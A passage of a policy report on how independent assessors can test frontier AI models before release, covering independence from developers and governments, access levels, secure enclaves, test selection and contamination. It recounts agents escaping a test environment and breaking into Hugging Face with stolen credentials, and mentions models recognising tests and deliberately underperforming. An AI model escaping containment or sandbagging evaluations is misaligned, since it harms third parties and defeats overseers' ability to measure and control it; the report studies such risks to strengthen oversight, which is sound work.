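A developer can also influence an assessment through its employees, who know things the assessor needs to know. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which released a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

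*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the two sides give different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details. The researchers accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three said they feared that the communications about their dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

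No public evidence settles which account is right. With a written rule on contact with the assessor, the researchers could have known beforehand what they were allowed to share and, if they broke no policy, cited the rule in their defence. The developer and assessor could agree on a list of employees who may speak to the assessor, what they may discuss, and a secure channel for confidential material. Other employees would need a way to contact the assessor without their manager's approval. The developer would promise not to punish anyone for an authorised conversation, and would tell the assessor within a few days if it dismissed or reassigned a named contact. The assessor should then check whether the remaining staff still answer its questions freely, though dismissing a contact does not prove retaliation.

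### Using the developer's expertise

One objection to separating the assessor from the developer is that the developer knows the model best. In its advice on designing outside evaluations, OpenAI notes that earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and judged a single answer, while today's models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. Even a fully independent assessor could badly underestimate such a model if its test harness were outdated, and so give false reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents outside assessments as a complement to the work of developers' internal teams.

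Assessors have a strong reason to consult the developer, but this does not justify giving the developer control of the assessment. The assessor can put its questions in writing, log the answers, and limit the discussion to how the model works and how to run it. The developer does not need to see the secret tasks, learn interim scores, or help decide what counts as a dangerous result.

The assessor should also treat a developer's advice differently depending on which way it moves the score. Suppose a model finds 28 of 50 flags in an assessor's test, and the developer suggests a setting that raises this to 33. The assessor can adopt the suggestion, because a capability test is meant to measure what the model can do and a developer rarely gains from making its model look more dangerous. If the suggestion lowers the score to 22, the assessor should keep the original setting unless it finds an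 error in that setting. In tests of safeguards, the assessor should be suspicious of suggestions that make the safeguards look stronger, since a developer benefits when attacks fail. To treat developers equally, the assessor should give every developer the same chance to suggest settings and report the results before and after each change.

A log cannot show what the developer left out, so the assessor still needs its own engineers to try settings the developer did not suggest. If nearly every choice in the log came from the developer, the assessor has become too dependent on the developer, even if all the advice was sound.

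### Independence from the government

Public money makes an assessor less dependent on developers but more dependent on the government. A government may want its country's developers to win customers abroad while also using their models in its own offices and armed forces and fighting one of them in court. The British institute is part of a ministry that also promotes the country's technology industry. The American centre has had more visible difficulties.

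Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports but continue testing internally. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. There is good evidence that the centre sharply reduced its public reporting, but the claims about who ordered this and why still rest on the Journal's unnamed sources. If an assessor publishes its findings on foreign models such as GLM-5.3 but keeps those on domestic models secret, readers should suspect favouritism, although confidentiality before release may explain part of the difference.

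The centre's leadership has also been unsettled. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Supporters of a closer link told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

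More money for the assessing body may come with informal control by ministers, but it does not have to. A method could give the head of the body a fixed term, allow dismissal only for stated reasons, and require ministers to put any instruction about a particular assessment in writing. Leaving the head's post vacant for a long time or making an unrecorded request to soften a result would then count as a breach.

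The NSA director both sets the standard for the classified cyber tests and applies it, which concentrates power further. The Federation of American Scientists warned in October that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. If the NSA set its threshold too high, for example, only the people who had chosen it would be able to notice.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers' money. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they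 do when authorising cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost but considers this manageable.

The proposal would separate the people who test a model from those who decide how to act on the results. But it protects the testers' independence much better from developers than from the government. The centres would work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA belongs to the same department. A centre that found fault with the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of the organisation that pays it. It would help if a different department held the contract for this work, or if Congress set aside several years of funding.

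The Defense Department also has a dispute with one of the developers, Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo put it. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),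 by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That ruling still stood in mid-November, while Anthropic was seeking a rehearing.

There is no public evidence that this dispute has affected a test result. But the agency that decides whether Anthropic's models cross a secret threshold is part of a department in litigation with Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check that it treats those models the same as OpenAI's or Google's. A department could also favour a developer whose model it relies on. It may be reluctant to find that model dangerous because a delay would disrupt its own work.

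The conflict-of-interest rules for individual testers can also apply to government departments. A department that is suing or sanctioning a developer, or is one of its large customers, could supply intelligence about threats but would take no part in running the assessment or judging the result. Another agency would do both, and an inspector with the necessary clearance would compare how that agency had treated models from different developers that had similar scores. This would be difficult to arrange in the United States, because the expertise in attacking networks is largely in the NSA. An institute in an allied country could repeat some of the tests, but it would have to declare its own government's interests, and the US government could interrupt its access, as it did with Britain's.

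## Securing enough access, information and time

An assessor that nobody can pressure may still miss a dangerous ability if it sees too little of the model. One team might question the public version for four days, while another has a month, a version that never refuses, and access to the model's reasoning. Their reports could disagree even if both teams did careful work. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate three things a developer can give or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed access that companies grant privately.

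### Access to the model

With black-box access, the assessor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token, and may let the assessor fine-tune the model on the assessor's own data. White-box access lets the assessor read and change the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), use its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result) and train it towards any objective.

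Some forms of black-box access reveal more about a model than others. Suppose an assessor asks a model 50 questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory. The public version refuses 30 and answers 12 of the other 20 correctly, or 24% of the total. The helpful-only version answers all 50 and gets 31 right, or 62%. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) An assessor with only the public version could not tell whether the model was able to answer the questions it refused.

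Tests on a helpful-only version can also mislead, because the training that removed its refusals may have made it worse at other things. The assessor can check this by giving it and the public version the same harmless tasks. If the public version solves 41 of 60 tasks and the helpful-only version solves 40, the two are probably close in ability, but if the helpful-only version solves only 30, the assessor should ask for a better one.

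Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors can use this text to help work out why a model failed. A model that misses a flag may never have found the weak server, may have found it just before a tool crashed, or may have stopped because the exercise looked harmful. The score is zero in each case, but only the first is evidence of limited ability. The assessor needs the raw text because a summary could leave out the line that explains the failure. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading this reasoning. It also warns that competition may push developers towards models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

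Rate limits cap how much an assessor can use the model per minute, and therefore how many attempts fit into the testing window. Suppose each attempt on the simulated hospital network uses 20 million tokens and the limit is 200,000 tokens a minute. One attempt then takes 100 minutes, and 20 attempts at each of 12 tasks would take almost 17 days of continuous running. With a limit five times higher, they would take a little over three days. An assessor with a one-week window and the lower limit would manage about eight attempts per task, and could easily miss something the model does in one attempt out of ten.

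Grey-box access can save some of this work. The assessor can read the probability that a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question, instead of estimating it by asking a hundred times. This helps much less with long tasks, where the model makes hundreds of choices and each depends on what happened before. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, which is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model.

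Researchers have used white-box methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that questioning alone missed. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model. Developers have good reason to be wary of granting this access, because researchers have already used token probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's architecture, and activations and gradients reveal more.

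### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues divide the information an assessor may need into four kinds: training data, the setup in which the public will use the model, the developer's own test results, and safeguards.

Access to training data helps an assessor tell whether a model worked something out or remembered it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a graphics language. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, which the model may have seen. An assessor may not need the whole dataset to check this. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have shown that outsiders can query a private training dataset without getting a copy.

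The setup includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model), the tools the model can use and its sampling settings. Without these, the assessor may test a weaker setup than the one customers will get.

Developers' own test results can reveal flaws in an assessor's work, but their usefulness depends on how much the developer shares. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR could not have used it to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests. Full reports and transcripts would let an assessor do so, though they may contain hazardous details that need redacting.

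In practice, developers have probably gone furthest in sharing information about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, details of known weaknesses, and the scores that the filters assign to requests. If assessors can see that a prompt scored just below the blocking threshold, they can use that to decide what to try next.

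### How long the assessor gets

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They consider one to three weeks enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and roughly gauge capabilities, but usually too short to design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. Even the UK institute's lightest tier of testing can take two weeks. IAPS wrote in 2026 that Apollo, METR and CAISI still lacked the time and access for rigorous testing.

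Proposed testing periods vary widely. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* asks for at least a week before release, which might be enough to run existing tests automatically. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Trump's order allows up to 30 calendar days (about 21 business days), which is roughly the minimum in the EU code.

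An assessor might need all twenty business days: two to connect its systems and check that it has the right version, five for the quick screen, seven for elicitation and red teaming, three to repeat doubtful runs and three for analysis. The developer's five days to comment on the draft are additional. The twenty days should start when the model works in the assessor's harness at the agreed rate limit, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by providing faulty access.

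A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model, which could leave the assessor with good results for a version that nobody will use. The best solution is for the developer to freeze a release candidate. If it cannot, it should list the changes in each new version. The assessor should then apply the same retesting rules as after release, and the time allowed for any full tests it has to repeat should start again.

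Some evaluators think a testing window before release is the wrong arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has a stake in this because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. Money is another obstacle. Jake Taylor, who helped start the American effort at NIST, writes in Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* that his team needed people working inside the labs but had neither the funding nor the access.

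### Access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels (ALs), which describe what the assessor receives. The ALs are separate from the AALs of Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | The model | Information | Time | What the assessor can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only version, earlier versions from training, raw reasoning and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, tools, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and rough levels of capability |
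| AL2 | AL1 plus token probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | AL1 plus the methods behind internal tests and more detailed settings | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary prompting misses, and specific weak points in safeguards |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, training towards any objective and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities and behaviour that may not show in the model's answers, and errors in the developer's own claims |

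The Code of Practice requires signatories to give evaluation teams "adequate" access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also provide information, time, computing and engineering support. Outside evaluators must get the same, but a developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

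The Code doesn't specify exactly what is appropriate in a given case, but it recognises three standards. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee compliance. Under that interpretation, the testing time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even AL1.

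They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today and suggest AL3 when, for example, a release decision depends on the results. Release decisions would depend on nearly every assessment in a government-run method, so their criteria point to AL3, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed model. A sensible default is AL1 for the quick screen and AL2 for full assessments, with selected AL3 tools where a reassuring result would lead the government to drop its objections.

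### Why access is not evidence

Leading developers have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the results are useful. An assessor could spend a month at AL3 and learn little if its tests were poor or the developer had never said what its safeguards should achieve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods, so it may be too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing".

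In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the assessor measured and which claims that supports. A worrying result takes less access to support than a reassuring one. If an assessor with ordinary black-box access sees the model reach a hospital's records server, the model has shown that it can, and deeper access would add little to that finding. If the model fails, the cause might be a refusal, a low rate limit, a poor harness or real inability, and the assessor needs much more access to tell these apart. A method can therefore accept a worrying result at any level of access but require a minimum level before the assessor may report a reassuring one. The report should also count the attempts lost to refusals, timeouts and rate limits. If these make up a quarter of all attempts, the assessor did not have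 the access agreed.

### Protecting the weights and the tests

Both sides also have information to protect. The developer wants to keep its weights and architecture from competitors and thieves, while the assessor wants to keep its tasks from the developer, which might train on them accidentally or deliberately. Tasks about national security may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy and define it with sets. Let P(D) be what the developer wants to keep private and R(A) what the assessor requires from it, and let P(A) and R(D) be the same with the roles swapped. There is a privacy problem if P(D) and R(A) overlap, for example because the assessor needs activations that the developer wants to hide. The problem is mutual if P(A) and R(D) overlap as well. This can happen even if the developer has no interest in the tasks themselves, because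 it wants assurance that the assessor is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get this is to watch the tests.

Most outside evaluators reach a closed model through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer can read every task. The Code of Practice forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators mostly have to trust such promises. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of tasks because they did not want to expose the fully private one.

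The main alternatives protect different things:

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Who could read the tests | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at the developer's site | Potentially everything, without the weights leaving the building | The developer, if the tests run on its machines | Needs skilled staff on site for weeks |
| Structured interface, which offers selected grey-box or white-box functions remotely | Whatever functions the developer builds | The developer | Takes engineering work, and the assessor cannot easily verify a promise not to keep logs |
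| Trusted intermediary that sees both sides' material | Whatever both sides entrust to it | The intermediary | The developer gives up some control, and both sides must find somebody they trust |
| Secure enclave | So far, mainly running fixed sets of prompts | Neither side, if the hardware and software are sound | Immature, and hard to use with large models or complex tests |

On-site testing is the most practical choice for white-box work today, and a structured interface is enough for most AL2 work. Neither hides the tests from a determined developer. An assessor can limit this exposure by using less sensitive tasks for most of the work and saving its best tasks for a more private setting.

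### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way for a developer and an assessor to share one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
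2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh encryption key for its memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip computes a hash of the software it is running and signs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. This step is called attestation.
4. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects and reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, provided those parts can only call functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
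5. Once both have approved, the enclave takes in the weights and the tests, runs them, and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed on.

Anthropic and the UK institute tried an early version of double-blind testing in 2024, but only with public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first use with confidential material in August 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. The evaluators had no access to the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts.

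The pilot is a real advance, but calling it "double-blind" somewhat overstates what it achieved. An enclave is private only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against the user. Here, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google. They also could not remove all of Google's proprietary code, so nobody outside the company could inspect everything that ran, and AVERI accepted this. A government could reduce the need to trust the developer by renting the enclave from an unconnected company and having someone else verify the attestation.

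Enclaves are harder to use at scale. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many processors with encrypted connections between them. It also ran fixed prompts, which is far simpler than running an agent on a simulated hospital network for hundreds of steps. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software ran the pilot, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. For now, enclaves suit tests that put secret questions to a model, and the rest of an assessment needs another arrangement.

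### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A developer could hand over a cautious model for testing and release a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout. The tested and released models probably differ more often for innocent reasons, such as an engineer compressing the model after testing to make it cheaper to run.

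There is no agreed way to check for this, but an assessor can combine several partial methods. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing about the model. This makes honest mistakes easier to catch, but a dishonest developer could give two versions the same identifier.

A hash of the weights is harder to fake. The developer computes it in front of the assessor when testing starts, along with hashes of the system prompt and the filter settings. On release day, an inspector repeats the calculation on the servers that the public will use. The hash shows whether anything has changed but not how much, so a harmless compression and a complete replacement look the same. The inspector also needs proof that the servers are running the files that were hashed. Attestation could provide this if the public version ran in an enclave too. According to *Making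 AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already offers a service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved to run in an enclave.

An assessor without access to the servers can compare the model's behaviour before and after release. For example, during testing the assessor puts 200 short questions to the model twice with the same settings and finds that 190 answers match. After release, the assessor asks the public model the same questions. If 188 answers match those from testing, the two models are probably the same or very close. If only 150 match, something has changed and the developer should explain what. This check takes little effort, and an assessor can repeat it every month. But it can miss a narrow change, such as training that affects only how the model responds to requests about hacking,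 so some of the questions should come from the areas the assessment covered.

The helpful-only version will never match the public one by either method. The developer should therefore record which base model each version came from and let the assessor inspect the training records that connect them. If the assessor can't confirm the link, it should say so in its report.

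## Choosing the tests and keeping them secret

Even with the right model and enough time, an assessor may learn little if the tasks measure the wrong ability or the answers were in the model's training data. Both problems are easier to prevent than to correct after testing.

### What a score can support

GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, use it to show how claims can go beyond the evidence for them. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions like these in those three subjects. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support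 to claims about general reasoning, although some developers have used it to support them.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability that the assessor wants to measure. External validity is the extent to which its results hold outside the test. The simulated hospital network could lack either. If an engineer had left the records server's password in a file on the first computer, a model could reach the server with almost no skill, and the test would have poor construct validity. The assessor can fix this by removing the file. If the network did demand skill but nobody was watching it for intruders, the test would have good construct validity, but the result would be weak evidence about hospitals with a security team. The assessor then has to add defenders or make a narrower claim.

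Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice to ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same three, among others, for evaluations in the EU. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. Developers can show it by, for instance, using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and reading records of what the model did. They can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which is a less demanding standard than agreement between two assessors who each build their own tasks.

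A government assessor could adopt all three requirements. But the Code gives examples of evidence without setting minimum amounts, so two developers could both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

### The selection procedure

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Part B explains how to choose among existing test sets. Like the Network's earlier points of agreement, the document covers only automated tests. It also leaves out agent tasks and how to build new tests. A pre-release assessment needs more than this, but the same selection steps work for other kinds of test.

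The assessor starts by defining precisely what the tests will measure (the construct) and what they will leave out. For example, "skill at hacking" is too vague to test, while "reaching a named server from an ordinary employee's login, without human help" is much more precise. If the construct has several parts, such as finding other machines and gaining wider permissions, the assessor should measure them separately, because a single score would not show which part stopped the model.

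The assessor next surveys existing test sets. Software such as Inspect comes with many public ones. For each candidate, the assessor records whether it measures the construct directly, predicts a real outcome, or is merely related to the construct. Multiple-choice questions about network security are merely related to the ability to move across a network, so the assessor would need evidence from threat models or experts that the two are correlated.

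Staff then read the tasks themselves. Suppose they check 40 of 120 questions and find that the answer key is wrong for six, or 15%. If that rate holds for the whole set, a model that knew every answer would score about 85%, and it could never reach a threshold of 90%. (This and the other numerical examples in this section are invented.)

The assessor next checks the difficulty of the test set. A set is saturated when its scores no longer separate the strongest models, as when three of them get 47, 48 and 49 out of 50. The International Network warns that sets that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. For a release decision, however, a low score on an easy set is more reassuring than a low score on a hard one, since a model that fails simple exercises is unlikely to manage difficult ones. The assessor therefore wants tasks on both sides of the threshold. It can also keep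 a saturated set to check its own equipment. If a frontier model suddenly scores 20 out of 50, a tool in the harness has probably broken.

A model that trained on the test tasks, or on others in the same format, may score higher than it would on unseen tasks, a problem called contamination. Test makers can mark their files with a canary string, a unique line of text that lets developers filter the files out of their training data, but this works only if developers do the filtering.

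The assessor can look for contamination by writing new tasks of the same kind. Suppose the model under test solves 40 of 50 public tasks but only 27 of 50 new ones. The new tasks might be harder, so the assessor also tests an older model, whose training ended before the public set appeared, on both sets. If that model solves 18 public tasks and 17 new ones, the two sets are about equally difficult, and contamination is the most likely explanation for the newer model's lower score on the new tasks.

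Finally, the assessor compares the cost of the remaining candidates, checks whether others have published results on them, and records why it chose or rejected each one.

### Where to spend the time

The International Network also warns that a decision to automate can push assessors towards whatever a machine can score easily. The main kinds of test give different evidence at very different costs:

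| Kind of test | What it adds | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Broad coverage of knowledge, easy to repeat after every update | Writing and checking the questions | Whether the model can act on what it knows |
| Agent tasks | Evidence that the model can carry out many steps with tools | Building realistic, sealed-off environments, and heavy computing for each attempt | Abilities that a poor harness fails to bring out |
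| Expert red teaming | Unexpected abilities and weak points in safeguards | Scarce specialists' time | Anything those particular specialists did not think to try |
| Human uplift studies | Evidence that people do better with the model than without it | Recruiting, training and supervising two groups of participants | Modest effects, if the groups are small |

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice on what to prioritise when money, computing, access or expertise is short, a question the Network had left open. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises evaluators to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. It recommends starting with light tests, going deeper where those give a signal,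 and stating the limits of the work in reports.

Screening first can greatly reduce the staff time needed. Suppose an assessor covers eight models a year in four risk areas, which makes 32 combinations, and that a screen takes one staff-week and an uplift study takes 30. Studying every combination would take 960 staff-weeks, or about 20 people working all year. Screening all 32 and studying only the five that look worrying would take 182 staff-weeks.

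A screen could clear a model it should have flagged. To check for this, the assessor could pick two of the cleared combinations at random each year and run the full study on them, which would bring the total to 242 staff-weeks. If either study finds serious uplift, the screen is too weak. Two clean results would prove little, but after several years the assessor would have some evidence of how well light tests predict the results of heavy ones, which nobody knew when AISI described its tiers in 2024.

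The EU Code has a similar structure. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's lifecycle and use the results to decide whether to investigate further. These lighter evaluations need not meet the requirements of Appendix 3.

Each kind of test comes in more and less burdensome versions. In a *Science* paper announced by the European Commission (2026), researchers at the EU's AI Office and Joint Research Centre and their co-authors make this point by drawing each evaluation approach as a curve. Each point on the curve is one version of the approach, with more samples or more advanced techniques, for example. They propose a three-step framework for deciding whether an evaluation is worth the burden it puts on the developer. Irregular, a company whose chief executive is one of the co-authors, says in its summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*, that this burden includes computing,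 development effort and disruption to a launch. It makes sense for a government to start with the least burdensome version of a test that could still change its decision.

### A worked selection record

This is how the record might look for the hospital example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to ask for a delay while hospitals, banks and software companies get early access |
| Construct | Reaching a named server from an ordinary employee's login, without human help |
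| Left out | Getting the first login, deceiving staff, and anything the attacker does after reaching the server |
| Candidates | A: 120 public multiple-choice questions on network security. B: 50 public flag exercises. C: 12 private simulated hospital networks |
| Link to the construct | A is related to it, B measures parts of it, C measures it directly |
| Inspection | A: wrong answer key for 6 of 40 questions checked. B: no faults found. C: one network had a leftover password, which staff removed |
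| Difficulty | A: saturated, with the last three models at 83% to 85%. B: the best model on sale solves 44 of 50. C: that model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and professional testers in 85% |
| Contamination | A and B: high risk, public since 2024. C: low risk, although four of the networks have run on one developer's servers |
| Running time | A: one hour. B: one day. C: just over three days at the agreed rate limit |
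| Choice | B for the quick screen, C for the threshold, A rejected |
| Known limits | No defenders watch the networks, so hospitals with security teams may be harder to attack |
| Approval | Names of those who chose, their declared interests, and the date |

The record keeps B despite the contamination risk because an inflated score in a screen would probably cause a false alarm, which does little harm. But B could not be used to decide whether to delay a release, since the developer could fairly object that its model had memorised the answers.

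*PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, has evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. An assessor with secret tasks cannot publish everything, but it can publish a hash of the record and deposit the full text with an inspector. Once the record is safe to release, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody rewrote the reasons after seeing the scores.

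### China's question banks

Chinese regulators have gone further than the Network by setting numerical requirements for their test sets. The country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies follow it when they assess a service and file the report with the authorities. Its successor, GB/T 45654, took effect as a national standard in November 2025 (the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)).

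Both documents describe a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, and disclosing trade secrets. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. The bank should change at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

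Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions that it should not answer, and may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 that it should. The 5% limit is a good idea, because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything. GB/T 45654 puts the 90% mark in its main text, and the question banks and refusal marks in a reference appendix.

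These tests measure whether a service produces forbidden content, so a government can learn very little from them about dangerous abilities. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, says that China's standards for generative AI reflect its leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, and questions how closely companies will follow them. The 2024 version included an instruction for providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but neither version's list of 31 risks has a separate category for them.

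Another problem with the method is that the pass mark is an average, which can hide a serious weakness. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 concern terrorism, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. A separate minimum score for each risk would solve this.

Independence is even weaker under TC260's rules, because the provider builds the question bank and may carry out the assessment itself. Two services that both score 92% may therefore have answered entirely different questions. GB/T 45654 also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to make a product safer, but if the same questions are reused in the final assessment, the score partly measures how well the model remembers them.

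### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations, rather than developers, supply an original dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes a leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty.

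This is a strong defence against contamination, and every developer faces the same test. But AITE measures general performance, and its tests are not based on any threat. It launched with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's question-and-answer page for the programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, lists the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and video events. According to the same page, scores on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. A high score on the genomics task would not show that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

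The design would also need changes before a government could use it for pre-release assessment. Developers can submit only the models they expect to do well. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a result might come after the launch. In the early phases, NIST picks datasets partly by how easy they are to add. A safety programme would have to include tests for the most serious threats, even if those tests are hard to build.

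### Public lists and rotating pools

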